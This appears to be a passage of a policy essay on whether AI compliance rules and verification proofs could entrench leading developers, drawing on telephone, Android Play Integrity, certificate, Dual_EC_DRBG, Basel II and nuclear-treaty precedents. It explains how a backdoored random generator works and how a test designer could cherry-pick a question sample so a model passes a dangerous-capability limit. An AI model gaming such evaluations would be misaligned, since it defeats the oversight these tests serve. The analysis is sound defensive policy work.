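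US telephone regulation offers a closer parallel to a compliance test. AT&T once forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment to its network. After the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) struck down that ban in 1968, AT&T required such equipment to connect through a protective device that AT&T supplied. The company argued that faulty equipment could damage the network. The concern was fair, but the requirement made competitors dependent on AT&T. In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration scheme instead. Any maker could sell a telephone, modem or answering machine that passed published technical tests, which covered only harm to the network and were not judged by AT&T.

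Open membership helped newcomers less in GSM, the European mobile phone standard. Manufacturers needed licences to the patents that the standard relied on. A few large companies licensed theirs to one another, while a newcomer with no patents to trade had to pay. Bekkers, Bart Verspagen and Jan Smits (2002) traced the market's concentration partly to these exchanges. Open membership also made the packed meeting in the wiring case possible, since anyone could join for a fee.

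Competition between sponsors helped even in the OOXML dispute. Microsoft had kept its older formats largely to itself, but it submitted the new one to a standards body when governments began to favour OpenDocument. It also promised not to enforce its patents against those who implemented the format. Competitors such as LibreOffice, a free office suite, could then work from thousands of pages of documentation, and Microsoft added OpenDocument support to Office in 2009. The documentation was an imperfect guide because, according to *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals*, the text ISO approved differed substantially from what Office 2007 produced.

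Free implementation and a criterion limited to the harm in question seem to have mattered more to entrants than a seat on the committee. Competing sponsors help mainly when one of them gains by making entry easier. These judgements rest on a handful of successes picked with hindsight, which can't show how often these measures work.

### Applying this to AI predicates

Suppose the boiler rule were a predicate. Let *y* be the water level when the fuel stops, L the lowest visible point and *d* the delay. Two versions are possible:

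R₁ = 1 exactly when y ≥ L

R₂ = 1 exactly when y ≥ L and d = 0

R₁ and R₂ both look like neutral safety rules, but a correctly mounted Hydrolevel device passes only R₁, even though it is equally safe. An AI rule could have the same effect if it required a model to refuse 99 per cent of dangerous requests and also to run a separate filter from an approved list. A developer that had trained the refusals into the model itself could meet the first requirement and still fail the rule because it didn't use an approved filter.

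Someone reading the boiler code on paper could notice the words "no time delay" and ask why they were there. The appeal court similarly pointed out that Hardin's second paragraph did not follow from his first. In the encoding described earlier, where "and" becomes addition, the "no time delay" clause would be one extra term, d², in an equation that may have millions. To find it, companies outside the drafting group would need the source code, a way to confirm that the code matches the verification key, and an engineer who can read it. The proofs also hide how other developers pass, so an excluded company could not easily compare its system with an accepted one, whereas a gas company could compare two fuel cut-offs.

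Criteria written as software protect entrants better than criteria written in prose in one respect. Hardin's letter worked because the ASME code needed interpreting and customers trusted ASME's interpretation. A published predicate gives everyone the same answer for the same inputs, and a developer that passes can show the proof to a customer who has been told it fails. A company that wanted to exclude a rival would have to influence the drafting of the predicate, or the lists and updates it relies on.

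Delay would harm an AI company more than it harmed Carlon. Plastic conduit was still useful when the 1984 and 1987 codes allowed it, but an AI model that waited three years for the next edition of a rule would be obsolete. A predicate can be corrected faster than a printed code, but its maintainers could add an exclusion just as quickly, without calling a meeting at which a rival could object.

An excluded developer might also have less legal protection than Carlon had. The jury awarded Carlon damages for the market harm caused by the exclusion itself, but not for the harm caused by governments adopting the code. If a legislature wrote a predicate into law after open lobbying by leading laboratories, American antitrust law would generally protect the lobbying, even if the laboratories intended to keep competitors out.

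## Cryptographic standards and device checks shaped by their sponsors

Similar disputes have arisen over criteria that computers check cryptographically. Phones, websites and random-number generators have all had valid certificates while critics objected to what the certificates covered or to how their sponsors had chosen the underlying numbers.

### What an Android phone proves

Google's Play Integrity service lets an app check the phone it is running on, using a form of remote attestation. A secure chip in the phone holds a key that Google has certified. The chip signs a report of whether the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) is locked and which key signed the operating system. Google's servers turn this and other signals into a verdict, and the app's own server determines how to respond.

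Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes the three verdicts, which Google tightened in May 2025. GrapheneOS is an independent operating system that adds security features to Android's open-source code and has so far run on Google's Pixel phones.

| Verdict | What the phone must show | Up-to-date Pixel running GrapheneOS | Certified phone with no updates for two years |
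|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | It is a physical Android device, locked or unlocked | Passes | Passes |
| Device | The bootloader is locked and the operating system is a certified manufacturer's version | Fails | Passes |
| Strong | Device integrity, plus security updates within the past year | Fails | Fails |

In simplified form, the predicate for the device verdict is

D = 1 exactly when b = locked and k ∈ C

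where *b* is the state of the bootloader, *k* is the key that signed the operating system, and C is the set of keys for systems that Google has certified. GrapheneOS has a locked bootloader but is not in C. To be in C, a device must pass hundreds of Google's compatibility tests, follow Android's security model and ship with Play Protect, Google's anti-malware software. One of the conditions for counting as a trustworthy phone is therefore carrying a Google product.

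GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* points out that an app can read the chip's signed report itself, without Google's verdict. Its developer could then accept any key in C or in a list G of the keys GrapheneOS publishes. The guide argues that apps reject GrapheneOS only because it does not license Google's mobile services. GrapheneOS has an interest in that conclusion, but its technical point is sound, because the same chip supplies the evidence either way and only the list of accepted keys differs. Developers would have to update G whenever GrapheneOS adds a key for a new phone model, and those with few GrapheneOS users have little reason to do so.

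### Google's reasons and the position in 2026

According to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, the service helps developers detect tampered apps, emulated phones and devices without recent security updates. These threats are real, since someone who has modified a phone's operating system can make a banking app misreport what it is doing. Google also cannot vouch for a system it has not tested. It stresses that the service itself doesn't block anyone, because each app's developer chooses how to respond to a verdict.

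These reasons support checking the bootloader better than they support the list. A phone that has missed two years of security updates gets the device verdict, while a fully updated GrapheneOS phone does not. An app could require the strong verdict, but Google estimated that its one-year rule would reduce the number of strong verdicts by about 14.5 per cent, so many ordinary customers would fail too. Google says the rule "might change in the future", and it can make that change without asking the app developers who depend on the rule.

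In 2026, Volkswagen owners using GrapheneOS reported that the company's app no longer let them control their cars, according to the volunteer-edited Consumer Rights Wiki (*Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems*, 2026). Volkswagen's support staff replied that the app relies on "certified Android standards". The wiki also reports that the Android version of the EU's digital identity wallet requires Play Integrity, Google's device check. The EU's age verification project listed Google's and Apple's device checks in its plans, and *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a post on the project's public forum, urged the developers to drop them. Such a check would add Google's criteria to the age limit set by lawmakers, so an adult with a valid passport could fail to prove their age because of their phone's operating system.

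GrapheneOS has since accused Google of asking phone makers whether they worked with the project and threatening them by citing licence terms, as Simons reports in *GrapheneOS claims Google is now waging war against it* (2026). TechSpot's *GrapheneOS accuses Google of pressuring phone makers to stay away* (2026) noted that the claims came from one side only. In July 2026, however, the EU's highest court upheld a €4.1 billion fine over Google's licensing, as Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine* reports. That case stemmed from a 2018 European Commission decision and did not concern Play Integrity.

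GrapheneOS is due to run on a Motorola phone, the Signature 27, but not before 2027, according to *GrapheneOS says Motorola jumped the gun with the Signature 27 launch* (Sharma, 2026). A second manufacturer would make the project less dependent on Google's hardware, but it would not change the verdict, because GrapheneOS would still need Google's certification to enter C.

Google's Play Integrity is better evidence that device checks entrench incumbents than that Google intended this effect. When app developers require the device verdict, Google judges operating systems that compete with its own, and a rival gains nothing by being more secure.

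### Trusted computing and Web Environment Integrity

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, warned of this outcome two decades earlier. Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD were then promoting "trusted computing", in which a chip records a fingerprint of a computer's hardware and software at startup. Programs and online services release protected data only if the fingerprint shows an approved state. In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) expected the main economic effect to be that incumbents would grow stronger at the expense of new entrants.

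In one of Anderson's examples, a law firm wants to switch from Microsoft Office to a free alternative. If a thousand clients have sent it protected documents, it needs a signed certificate from each before it can move its files. Operating systems would also have to pass a security evaluation, which Anderson criticised as "expensive enough to keep out the free software community" but lax enough to let poor commercial code through. Anyone may modify free software, but each modified version would need a new certificate.

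Defenders of the technology replied that condemning it for what a bad application might do was like banning encryption because criminals use it. On personal computers, Anderson's worst predictions did not come true. Most people use the chips for tasks such as disk encryption, and Linux still runs on ordinary PCs. Phones have come closer to what he predicted. Anderson wrote that people could always turn trusted computing off, but that their applications might then stop working. Volkswagen owners who use GrapheneOS are in roughly that position.

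In 2023 Google engineers proposed a similar check for websites, called Web Environment Integrity. A browser would ask an attester, such as Google Play on Android, for a signed statement about the device and pass it to the site. According to 9to5Google, the aims included detecting fake social media engagement, automated advertising traffic and cheating in web games. Critics objected that it would bring digital locks to the open web. A new browser or operating system would have needed an attester willing to vouch for it and sites willing to trust that attester.

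The proposal's drafters saw the danger and considered having the browser behave as if it did not support the feature for a small percentage of combinations of browser and site. If the share were 5 per cent, a shop that turned away every visitor without a statement would lose 5 per cent of its genuine customers. It would therefore have to keep another way to admit visitors, which newcomers could use too.

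That November, Google (2023) announced that the Chrome team was no longer considering the proposal and would test a narrower check for media embedded in Android apps. Rival browser makers, including Mozilla, had opposed the original proposal. They had the chance to do so because Google published it as a draft web standard, whereas Google can change Play Integrity as it would any of its other products.

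### Extended-validation certificates

An ordinary website certificate proves that whoever runs a site controls its web address. An extended-validation certificate also shows that the certificate's seller has checked the legal identity of the organisation behind the site. The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate sellers and browser makers, wrote the extended-validation criteria. The sellers gained a more expensive product when cheap automated certificates were pushing prices down.

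Microsoft's Internet Explorer 7 began showing a green address bar for sites with these certificates in early 2007, while the criteria were still a draft. The draft covered incorporated companies and public bodies but not unincorporated businesses, so many sole traders and partnerships could not get the green bar. Small firms complained in the press. Version 1.0, published that June, admitted unincorporated businesses that had registered with a recognised agency. The exclusion was short, and nothing suggests that the Forum wanted it. Company registers are easy to check, and the drafters had made that check a condition of getting the green bar, which made a site look trustworthy.

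The certificates could also mislead even when every statement in them was true. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", the same name as the payments company, and obtained an extended-validation certificate for it. Registration cost $100 and the certificate $77. At the time, Apple's Safari browser showed only the company's name in the address bar, not the web address, so Carroll's page looked like the payments company's.

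In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Google researchers Thompson, Shelton and colleagues tested whether displaying the company name helped users. They removed it for some Chrome users and found no meaningful change in behaviour, such as whether people entered passwords or card details. Apple had already dropped the company name from Safari in 2018, and Chrome and Firefox moved it into a menu in autumn 2019. Browser makers could end the advantage because they controlled the display and did not sell the certificates.

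### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption fails if an attacker can predict the keys, so computers make them with random-number generators. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST published a standard with four generators. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, had promoted one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG.

The generator uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. The generator holds a secret number *s* and computes

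output = x(sQ) and next s = x(sP)

where x() is the first coordinate of a point. There is some number *d* for which P = dQ, but finding it from P and Q alone is infeasible. Someone who chose *d* first and calculated P from it would know it, and nobody else could tell. That person could take the point sQ behind an output and calculate

d · (sQ) = s · (dQ) = sP

which gives the generator's next secret number and everything it produces afterwards. The standard drops 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try at most 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possibilities and compare them with the next output. A laptop can do that quickly.

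Cryptographers raised doubts early. In 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked a colleague on the project where Q came from. According to emails NIST later released, the colleague replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key, and that the NSA had rejected generating Q another way. In early 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the output was slightly biased. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented the *d* problem at a conference in August 2007, but said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. The generator was also far slower than the other three, which left few technical reasons to choose it.

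An appendix to the standard let developers generate their own points, but products that needed federal certification had to use the official pair, so they could not use the safer option. NIST's testing programme validated dozens of implementations. RSA Security made the generator the default in its widely used toolkit, and Reuters reported in December 2013 that it did so under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products. The version in OpenSSL, a free encryption library, passed validation despite a bug that made it fail in real use, and nobody had noticed the bug, which suggests that nobody had used that version.

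Each validation correctly certified that a product had given the right answers for Dual_EC_DRBG with the approved points, but this did not protect users against anyone who knew *d*. In September 2013, newspapers published leaked documents on an NSA programme costing $250 million a year. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) recounts that the programme's aims included influencing standards for commercial cryptography, and that the newspaper reports gave Dual_EC_DRBG as an example of a standard with a back door. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) treats the back door as established. Nobody has published *d*, so the evidence for it consists of the leaked documents and the generator's design. NIST advised against using the generator later in September 2013, and removed it from the draft of its revised standard in April 2014.

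In December 2015 the firewall maker Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its products, which used Dual_EC_DRBG with Juniper's own value of Q. Researchers found that somebody had replaced that value in 2012. Whoever chose the new one could probably decrypt customers' traffic without changing the rest of the generator. A list of approved keys or a test-set fingerprint in a compliance predicate would need protection against the same kind of swap.

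### The elliptic-curve seeds

Once the NSA had promoted a suspect standard, people looked harder at its other contributions. Since 2000 NIST has recommended several elliptic curves for digital signatures, and they now secure much of the web. Those over prime fields have the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

where *p* is a large prime number. To get *b*, the designers ran an arbitrary 160-bit "seed" through a hash function. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and nobody could have picked a convenient *b* and worked back to a seed. But the designers could have tried seed after seed until one gave a curve with a weakness that only they knew about. The NSA supplied the seeds without explanation.

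The best available explanation was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician who died in 2023, had produced the seeds by hashing a joke about deserving a raise, then forgotten the exact words. Amateur investigators spent years trying to guess the sentence. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that the seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator started from the clock.

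Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result with a new program (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The method initializes drand48, a standard Unix function, with the current time in seconds, takes 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed, and rejects those that give an unsuitable curve. For P-256, the most widely used of the curves, the time was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate. A coincidence is practically impossible, because even allowing every 32-bit clock time and 8,000 candidates after each, the method can produce only about 2⁴⁵ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds.

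Valsorda also worked out how much room this left for a back door. If the agency had tried every second of 1997 and 1998, about 63 million, and picked among, say, the first 16 suitable candidates for each, it would have had about a billion choices, or 2³⁰. To expect a weak curve among them, it would have needed a weakness that affects at least one curve in roughly a billion and that researchers have missed for over 25 years. The finding rules out a hypothetical attack described by Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, which needed 70 bits of freedom in the choice of seed. Valsorda could not explain why about half the suitable seeds went unpublished, but allowing for 16 candidates per second more than covers this.

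The curves were almost certainly not rigged, but Valsorda writes that suspicion of them harmed confidence in robust systems. He now recommends the NIST curves over Curve25519, a competing design by Bernstein. Suspicion can also serve a rival's interests. Koblitz and Menezes recall in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that in the early 1990s supporters of RSA, a patented signature method, accused the NSA of hiding a back door in the government's alternative. A developer whose system fails an unexplained AI test could make a similar accusation, and the test's designers could not refute it without records. A saved copy of the program and its start times would have settled the matter of the curves in 2000.

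### Choosing numbers that anyone can check

A public recipe is not enough if its author can try many recipes in private. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) models a designer, Jerry, who must produce a curve E, a point P and supporting data S that satisfy the public's test:

A(E, P, S) = 1

Jerry can pass A without cheating by generating candidate curves until one passes both A and his own secret test. If his secret weakness affects one curve in *n*, he needs about *n* attempts, so his success depends on how many attempts the public would accept as natural.

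One popular defence, used by the Brainpool group in Germany in 2005, is to derive the seed from a familiar constant such as π, which nobody can have tampered with. A designer can still choose between π, *e* and the square root of 2, between several hash functions, and between many ways of writing the constant as input. *How to manipulate curve standards* demonstrates this with a plausible-looking 224-bit curve that has the letters BADA55 in one of its coefficients. A given string of six digits appears in a 56-digit hexadecimal number about once in 330,000 attempts, and the paper found enough reasonable-sounding variations to produce one.

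A better defence is to leave the designer almost no choices. Bernstein selected Curve25519 by publishing the security and speed requirements and then looking for the smallest coefficient that met them. The smallest candidates were 358,990, 464,586 and 486,662. Bernstein rejected the first two for a stated technical reason and used the third. Readers can disagree with the requirements, but they can see all of them, and the method leaves no room for a designer to secretly try thousands of alternatives.

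Several parties who distrust each other can generate a random number together. Each picks a number and publishes a commitment to it, and once all the commitments are in, they reveal the numbers and add them. If three parties choose 7, 2 and 9 and keep only the last digit of the sum, the result is 8. The result is unpredictable as long as one of them chose at random. The last party to reveal can still refuse after seeing what the total would be, so the rules must fix in advance what happens if it does.

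Some zero-knowledge proof systems have a problem similar to that of *d*. Their public parameters come from a secret number, and anyone who keeps it can forge proofs of false statements. The cryptocurrency Zcash had six people create its parameters jointly in 2016, so that forging would require all six to keep their shares. Ethereum collected more than 140,000 contributions for its own parameters in 2023. A regulator could have developers, universities and rival states create parameters jointly in the same way, or require a proof system that has no such secret.

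The same methods would help with tests in AI rules. Suppose a model answers 22 per cent of a large bank of dangerous questions correctly, and the limit is 20 per cent on a sample of 100. A designer who favoured that developer could privately draw 20 samples and publish the one with the lowest score, which would average about 14 per cent. The published sample would look random, and a proof of the score would still be valid. To prevent this, the regulator could publish a commitment to the whole bank, then use a jointly generated random number to pick the questions. A compute threshold can't come from a random draw, but whoever sets it can publish the data, the calculation and the rejected alternatives, as Bernstein did for 486,662.

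## Whether control over the rules entrenches incumbents

Influence over a rule becomes entrenchment only if the rule gives the incumbent an advantage that rivals can't compete away. An AI rule could do this by five routes, and each would leave different traces:

| Route | How it works | What we would see |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Every developer pays the same amount, whatever its size | Small developers leave the market, stop growing just below the threshold or sell themselves to larger ones |
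| Excluded methods | The criterion requires a particular technique as well as a safe result | A developer whose model is equally safe fails |
| Exemptions | Existing models or states escape the duty | Leaders keep using things that nobody else may build |
| Ceilings | A limit holds everyone at roughly their current level | Followers that were catching up before the limit stop catching up |
| Control over changes | Leaders decide when and how to revise the rule | Revisions suit the leaders' next products, and rivals' proposals wait |

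Leaders also pull ahead by making better products, so these traces are evidence of entrenchment only when compared with a baseline, such as firms the rule doesn't cover or the years before it took effect.

### Fixed and proportional costs

A developer's compliance bill is roughly

F + kC

where F is an amount that every developer pays, C is the developer's spending on compute, and *k* is the extra cost per dollar of compute. Suppose F is $20 million a year and *k* is zero. A developer with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1 per cent of it, and one with $200 million pays 10 per cent.

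If F is zero, *k* is 1 per cent, and both developers spend 40 per cent of their revenue on compute, the large one pays $80 million and the small one $800,000, which is 0.4 per cent of revenue for each. An entrant funded by investors may spend more on compute than it earns, in which case even a proportional cost takes a larger share of its revenue, though the same share of its training budget.

Training budgets are often the better yardstick, because an entrant has to pay for training before it has any revenue. Start-up C in the compute threshold example trains with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If it rents chips for $2 an hour and uses them at 40 per cent of their rated 10¹⁵ operations per second, the run costs about $28 million. A fixed cost of $20 million would add 72 per cent to that, but less than 5 per cent to the training bill of developer B, which uses 15 times the compute.

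An exemption for small firms changes who bears the fixed cost:

| Annual revenue | $20 million cost, no exemption | Same cost, exempt up to $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 10% | 0% |
| $510 million | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| $2 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Exempting the smallest firms spares them the cost of compliance, but that cost jumps when a firm outgrows the exemption. A developer whose revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million might spend all of the extra $20 million on compliance. The revenue tests in California and New York create such a jump at $500 million, though nobody has yet measured its size. If it were large, developers would cluster just below the threshold.

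### What kind of cost proofs impose

Xia and colleagues' November 2026 measurements help separate the two kinds of cost. For a model with 7 billion parameters, proving one step of fine-tuning took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as the step itself. At 5,000 times, proving C's whole $28 million training run would cost about $140 billion. No developer of any size could pay that, so a rule requiring such a proof would amount to a ban on training.

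Cheaper designs still impose a mainly proportional cost. Xia and colleagues describe one in which the developer commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning, and secure hardware later re-runs a random sample of them. This added 11 to 36 per cent to the cost of training. If those percentages held for full training runs, C would pay $3 million to $10 million and B would pay $46 million to $150 million, the same share of each budget.

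Proofs about a finished model need far less machine time. Proving time for zkLLMPoT does not depend on how long the developer trained the model, and it rises more slowly than the model's size. Liang and colleagues needed 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, so a model roughly ten times larger took two to three times as long. Large models therefore have a slight advantage per parameter, but the amounts of money are small. The 18 hours of proving for a 500-question test would cost less than $40 at $2 an hour.

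The cost of spot-checking a running service tends to be fixed, whatever the company's size. Suppose a company secretly answers 1 per cent of its customers' requests with a cheaper model. A verifier that demands proofs for 500 random requests is over 99 per cent likely to catch at least one substitution, whether the company answers a million requests a day or a billion. A regulator that wants equal assurance about every company will therefore ask each for about the same number of proofs. Xia and colleagues cite about 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 500 proofs would take 125 hours of chip time, or about $250.

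The fixed cost that matters is therefore probably labour. Xia and colleagues could not get one of the provers to work on a 7-billion-parameter model in any configuration they tried. They also made four engineering changes to another prover, which together cut its time from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. In the auditing framework of Scaramuzza and colleagues, an architect and a machine-learning engineer must first define each audit and pick a proof system for it. A leading laboratory can employ a team to do this, while an entrant has to hire one or rely on shared software. Sharing software is realistic, since Scaramuzza and colleagues found that the overhead of theirs stayed stable and became negligible as the proofs grew. Neither group estimated the labour cost. The $20 million above is an assumption, and the claim that proofs shut out small developers is plausible but unmeasured.

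### Market concentration after the EU's data-protection law

A rule that applies to everyone can also favour large firms if it leads customers to choose them. Regulators could enforce the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) from 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's global revenue. Websites use outside vendors for advertising, hosting and counting visitors, and these vendors handle visitors' personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, visited more than 27,000 popular sites throughout 2018, appearing to each site as a French user, and recorded which vendors it contacted.

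One week after enforcement began, the sites used 15 per cent fewer vendors. Three-quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline, which makes other causes unlikely. Sites tended to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent, mostly because Google's and Facebook's shares grew. Whether a site asked visitors for consent made no difference, which suggests that the websites' own choices drove the change. Sites may prefer vendors they know to limit their legal risk.

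Whether this counts as entrenchment depends on how long it lasted. By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where sites had 6 per cent fewer vendors and concentration was 6.3 per cent higher. Johnson and colleagues trust the one-week figures more than the later ones, because vendor use had been growing for years and they had no clean comparison group. That growth may therefore have hidden a lasting effect. The recovery may also reflect weak enforcement, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020.

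Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues also found higher concentration using different data. Their paper, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that most vendors lost market share.

Google and Facebook gained from the law without having sponsored it, so an incumbent can benefit from a rule it doesn't control. A hospital or bank that buys an AI model under a strict liability law might choose the best-known developer for the same reason. A compliance proof could weaken that preference, because an unknown developer could show the buyer the same evidence as a famous one.

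### Banks that measured their own risk

Banking provides the best evidence of what happens when large firms supply the measurements used to regulate them. Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses if borrowers default. The international agreement Basel II let banks calculate their required capital from their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default. This option required an expensive, regulator-approved risk-management system, so in Germany only the largest banks took it up, while smaller ones stayed with standard figures.

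*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies German loans from 2007, when the new system began, to 2012. Large banks moved their loans to the system one portfolio at a time, as regulators approved each model. The same company could therefore have a loan under the new system from one bank and a loan from another bank that had not yet moved it. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but only the first bank's estimate affected how much capital that bank had to hold.

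For the same company in the same year, the default estimates that counted towards capital requirements were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that did not. Actual losses on the loans under the new system were similar or higher, and so were the interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew the risk. The gap was widest for banks short of capital. Using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

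The large banks used this to grow. If a bank's estimate cuts its required capital by 15 per cent, the capital that once supported €100 million of loans can support about €118 million. Behn and colleagues found that the banks using their own models increased lending by about 9 per cent relative to the others. Regulators wanted some of this increase, since the new system was meant to make lending to safe borrowers cheaper. But the banks underestimated defaults most for those borrowers.

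Scholars disagree about whether the large banks engineered this. Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, argues that they captured the process. The Basel Committee, the group of regulators that wrote the agreement, had set out to keep overall capital at least level and to make competition more equal. Its 2006 impact study instead projected that capital requirements would fall by up to 26.7 per cent for banks using the most advanced models and rise by 1.7 per cent for banks on the standard figures. Lall argues that the outcome reversed these aims because the large international banks reached the negotiating table first and policy reflected their preferences.

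*Transnational regulatory capture?* (Young 2012) uses archives and interviews with participants in the same negotiations. Young agrees that bank lobbyists had unprecedented access, but found that this access did not always give them influence, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. *The political economy of financial regulation* uses leaked voting records from the Committee and finds that a regulator was 30 per cent more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's leading bank opposed it. This suggests that banks could work through their own governments as well as through the Committee.

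Lall and Young can both be right. Banks may have lost many of the arguments Young traced but still won the option to use their own models, which was enough to produce the advantage that Behn and colleagues measured. That advantage existed whether or not the banks had intended it.

The EU Code of Practice similarly lets AI developers define their own risk tiers and acceptance criteria. However, this applies to every signatory, not only the largest, so a small developer can be lenient with itself too. Researchers cannot yet repeat Behn and colleagues' comparison for AI, because there is no matching group of developers whose models face a standard test. The claim that self-assessment favours incumbents in AI therefore rests on analogy with banking.

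### Criteria that exclude a rival's method

Hydrolevel's fuel cut-off and Carlon's plastic conduit show that a criterion can shut out a rival's technique, and Google's Play Integrity service shows that a cryptographic check can do the same. There is no known comparable case in frontier AI law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, so they can choose their own methods.

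Compulsory proofs could entrench incumbents by accident. The zkLLMPoT system handles one kind of model, the decoder-only transformer, which is the standard design for language models. Its engineers can swap in new components, but somebody has to write them first. Until then, a start-up with a different kind of model could be unable to produce a proof, however safe the model was, while its larger rivals would have tools that fit their products.

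Incumbents would not necessarily gain, because zkLLMPoT requires a known architecture, which suits developers who publish their models better than it suits the leading laboratories. It is therefore a conjecture that the choice of proof method would exclude some AI developers, and it is uncertain which ones it would exclude.

### Exemptions and the 1967 cut-off

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how durable an exemption can be. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a weapon before 1 January 1967, a date that had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. France and China did not join until 1992, but they qualified because they had tested in 1960 and 1964. India first tested in 1974 and can never qualify, so it could join only by giving up its weapons.

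Any of the five members of the closed group can also block changes to the treaty, including a new definition. An amendment needs a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, which gave the other members some leverage over its renewal. They gave up that leverage in 1995 by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely.

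Defenders of the treaty argue that its unequal rule also made the world safer. In the preamble, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the parties say they believe that the spread of nuclear weapons "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war". In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but more than 60 years later there are nine. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty in 1991 as a state without them. The treaty does not deserve all the credit, since American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged countries from building nuclear weapons. But its inspections made secret programmes harder, which reassured members about their neighbours.

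Putting the cut-off in the past also avoided giving every country with a weapons programme a reason to test before a deadline. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, gave models released before 2 August 2025 two extra years to comply, and developers knew the date a year in advance, so they could hurry a release. Existing AI laws do contain exemptions that could entrench incumbents, but there is no evidence that any developer has gained a lasting advantage from them. An exemption for a company or a state would last longer than one for a particular model, which loses its value once the model is outdated.

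### Control over later changes

A rule that starts out fair can come to favor incumbents if they control its updates. In AI, there is more direct evidence of influence here than on most of the other routes, because the amendments made for SB 53's opponents left only the legislature able to change its threshold. But the amendments are not evidence that smaller rivals lost anything, since a threshold that doesn't cover leading models doesn't cover most entrants' models either. Evidence of entrenchment would look more like Google's device check, where Google revises the conditions that competing operating systems have to meet. Compliance proofs would create many such positions, because somebody has to maintain their lists and keys. Nobody holds those positions in AI law yet, so their effect on competition can't be measured.

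### Ceilings and the open-weight gap

Whether a ceiling would freeze the ranking depends on how fast followers are catching up. Models with downloadable weights give a useful measure, because their developers are mostly trailing the leaders and anyone can build on the results. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight models on 3 December 2026 and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index of many benchmarks:

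| Model | Score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (best closed model) | 368 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open-weight model, Chinese) | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo (best American open-weight model) | 323 | 177 |

The gap has fluctuated. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 at 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days and Kimi K3 at 95. Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Public questions can leak into training data, so the longer figure may be more accurate. The leading laboratories may also have stronger models they have not released.

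On any of these figures, a ceiling on capability at the level of today's best public model would let followers catch up within about a year. The leaders would lose their advantage unless they already had better private models and the agreement exempted those models. Freezing everyone's stock of chips would instead preserve the ranking, as it did for states L and F in the treaty example. Both outcomes are conjecture, because no ceiling on training or capability is in force among the leading developers. American export controls are the closest real case, but they restrict only the followers, and Chinese laboratories still make the best open-weight models.

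### The evidence against entrenchment

The short open-weight gap is the best reason to doubt that current rules protect the leaders. If they did, followers should be falling further behind, and they are not clearly doing so. But this evidence is limited because the gap mostly reflects years without binding rules. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and New York's law has yet to begin. Some followers are also very large companies, such as Amazon, which could easily pay a $20 million fixed cost. And followers that match the leaders' benchmark scores may still fail to win customers. The GDPR studies found that websites dropped small vendors whose technology had not got worse.

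Exemptions for small firms are more direct evidence against entrenchment through fixed costs. SB 53's heavier duties, the amended RAISE Act and Anthropic's proposals all have size tests that spare small firms, which a company hoping to burden its smallest rivals would not want. These tests protect start-ups but not the mid-sized developers most likely to overtake a leader. The EU's presumption at 10²⁵ operations has no revenue test, so any effect of fixed costs on small developers' behaviour would appear first in Europe.

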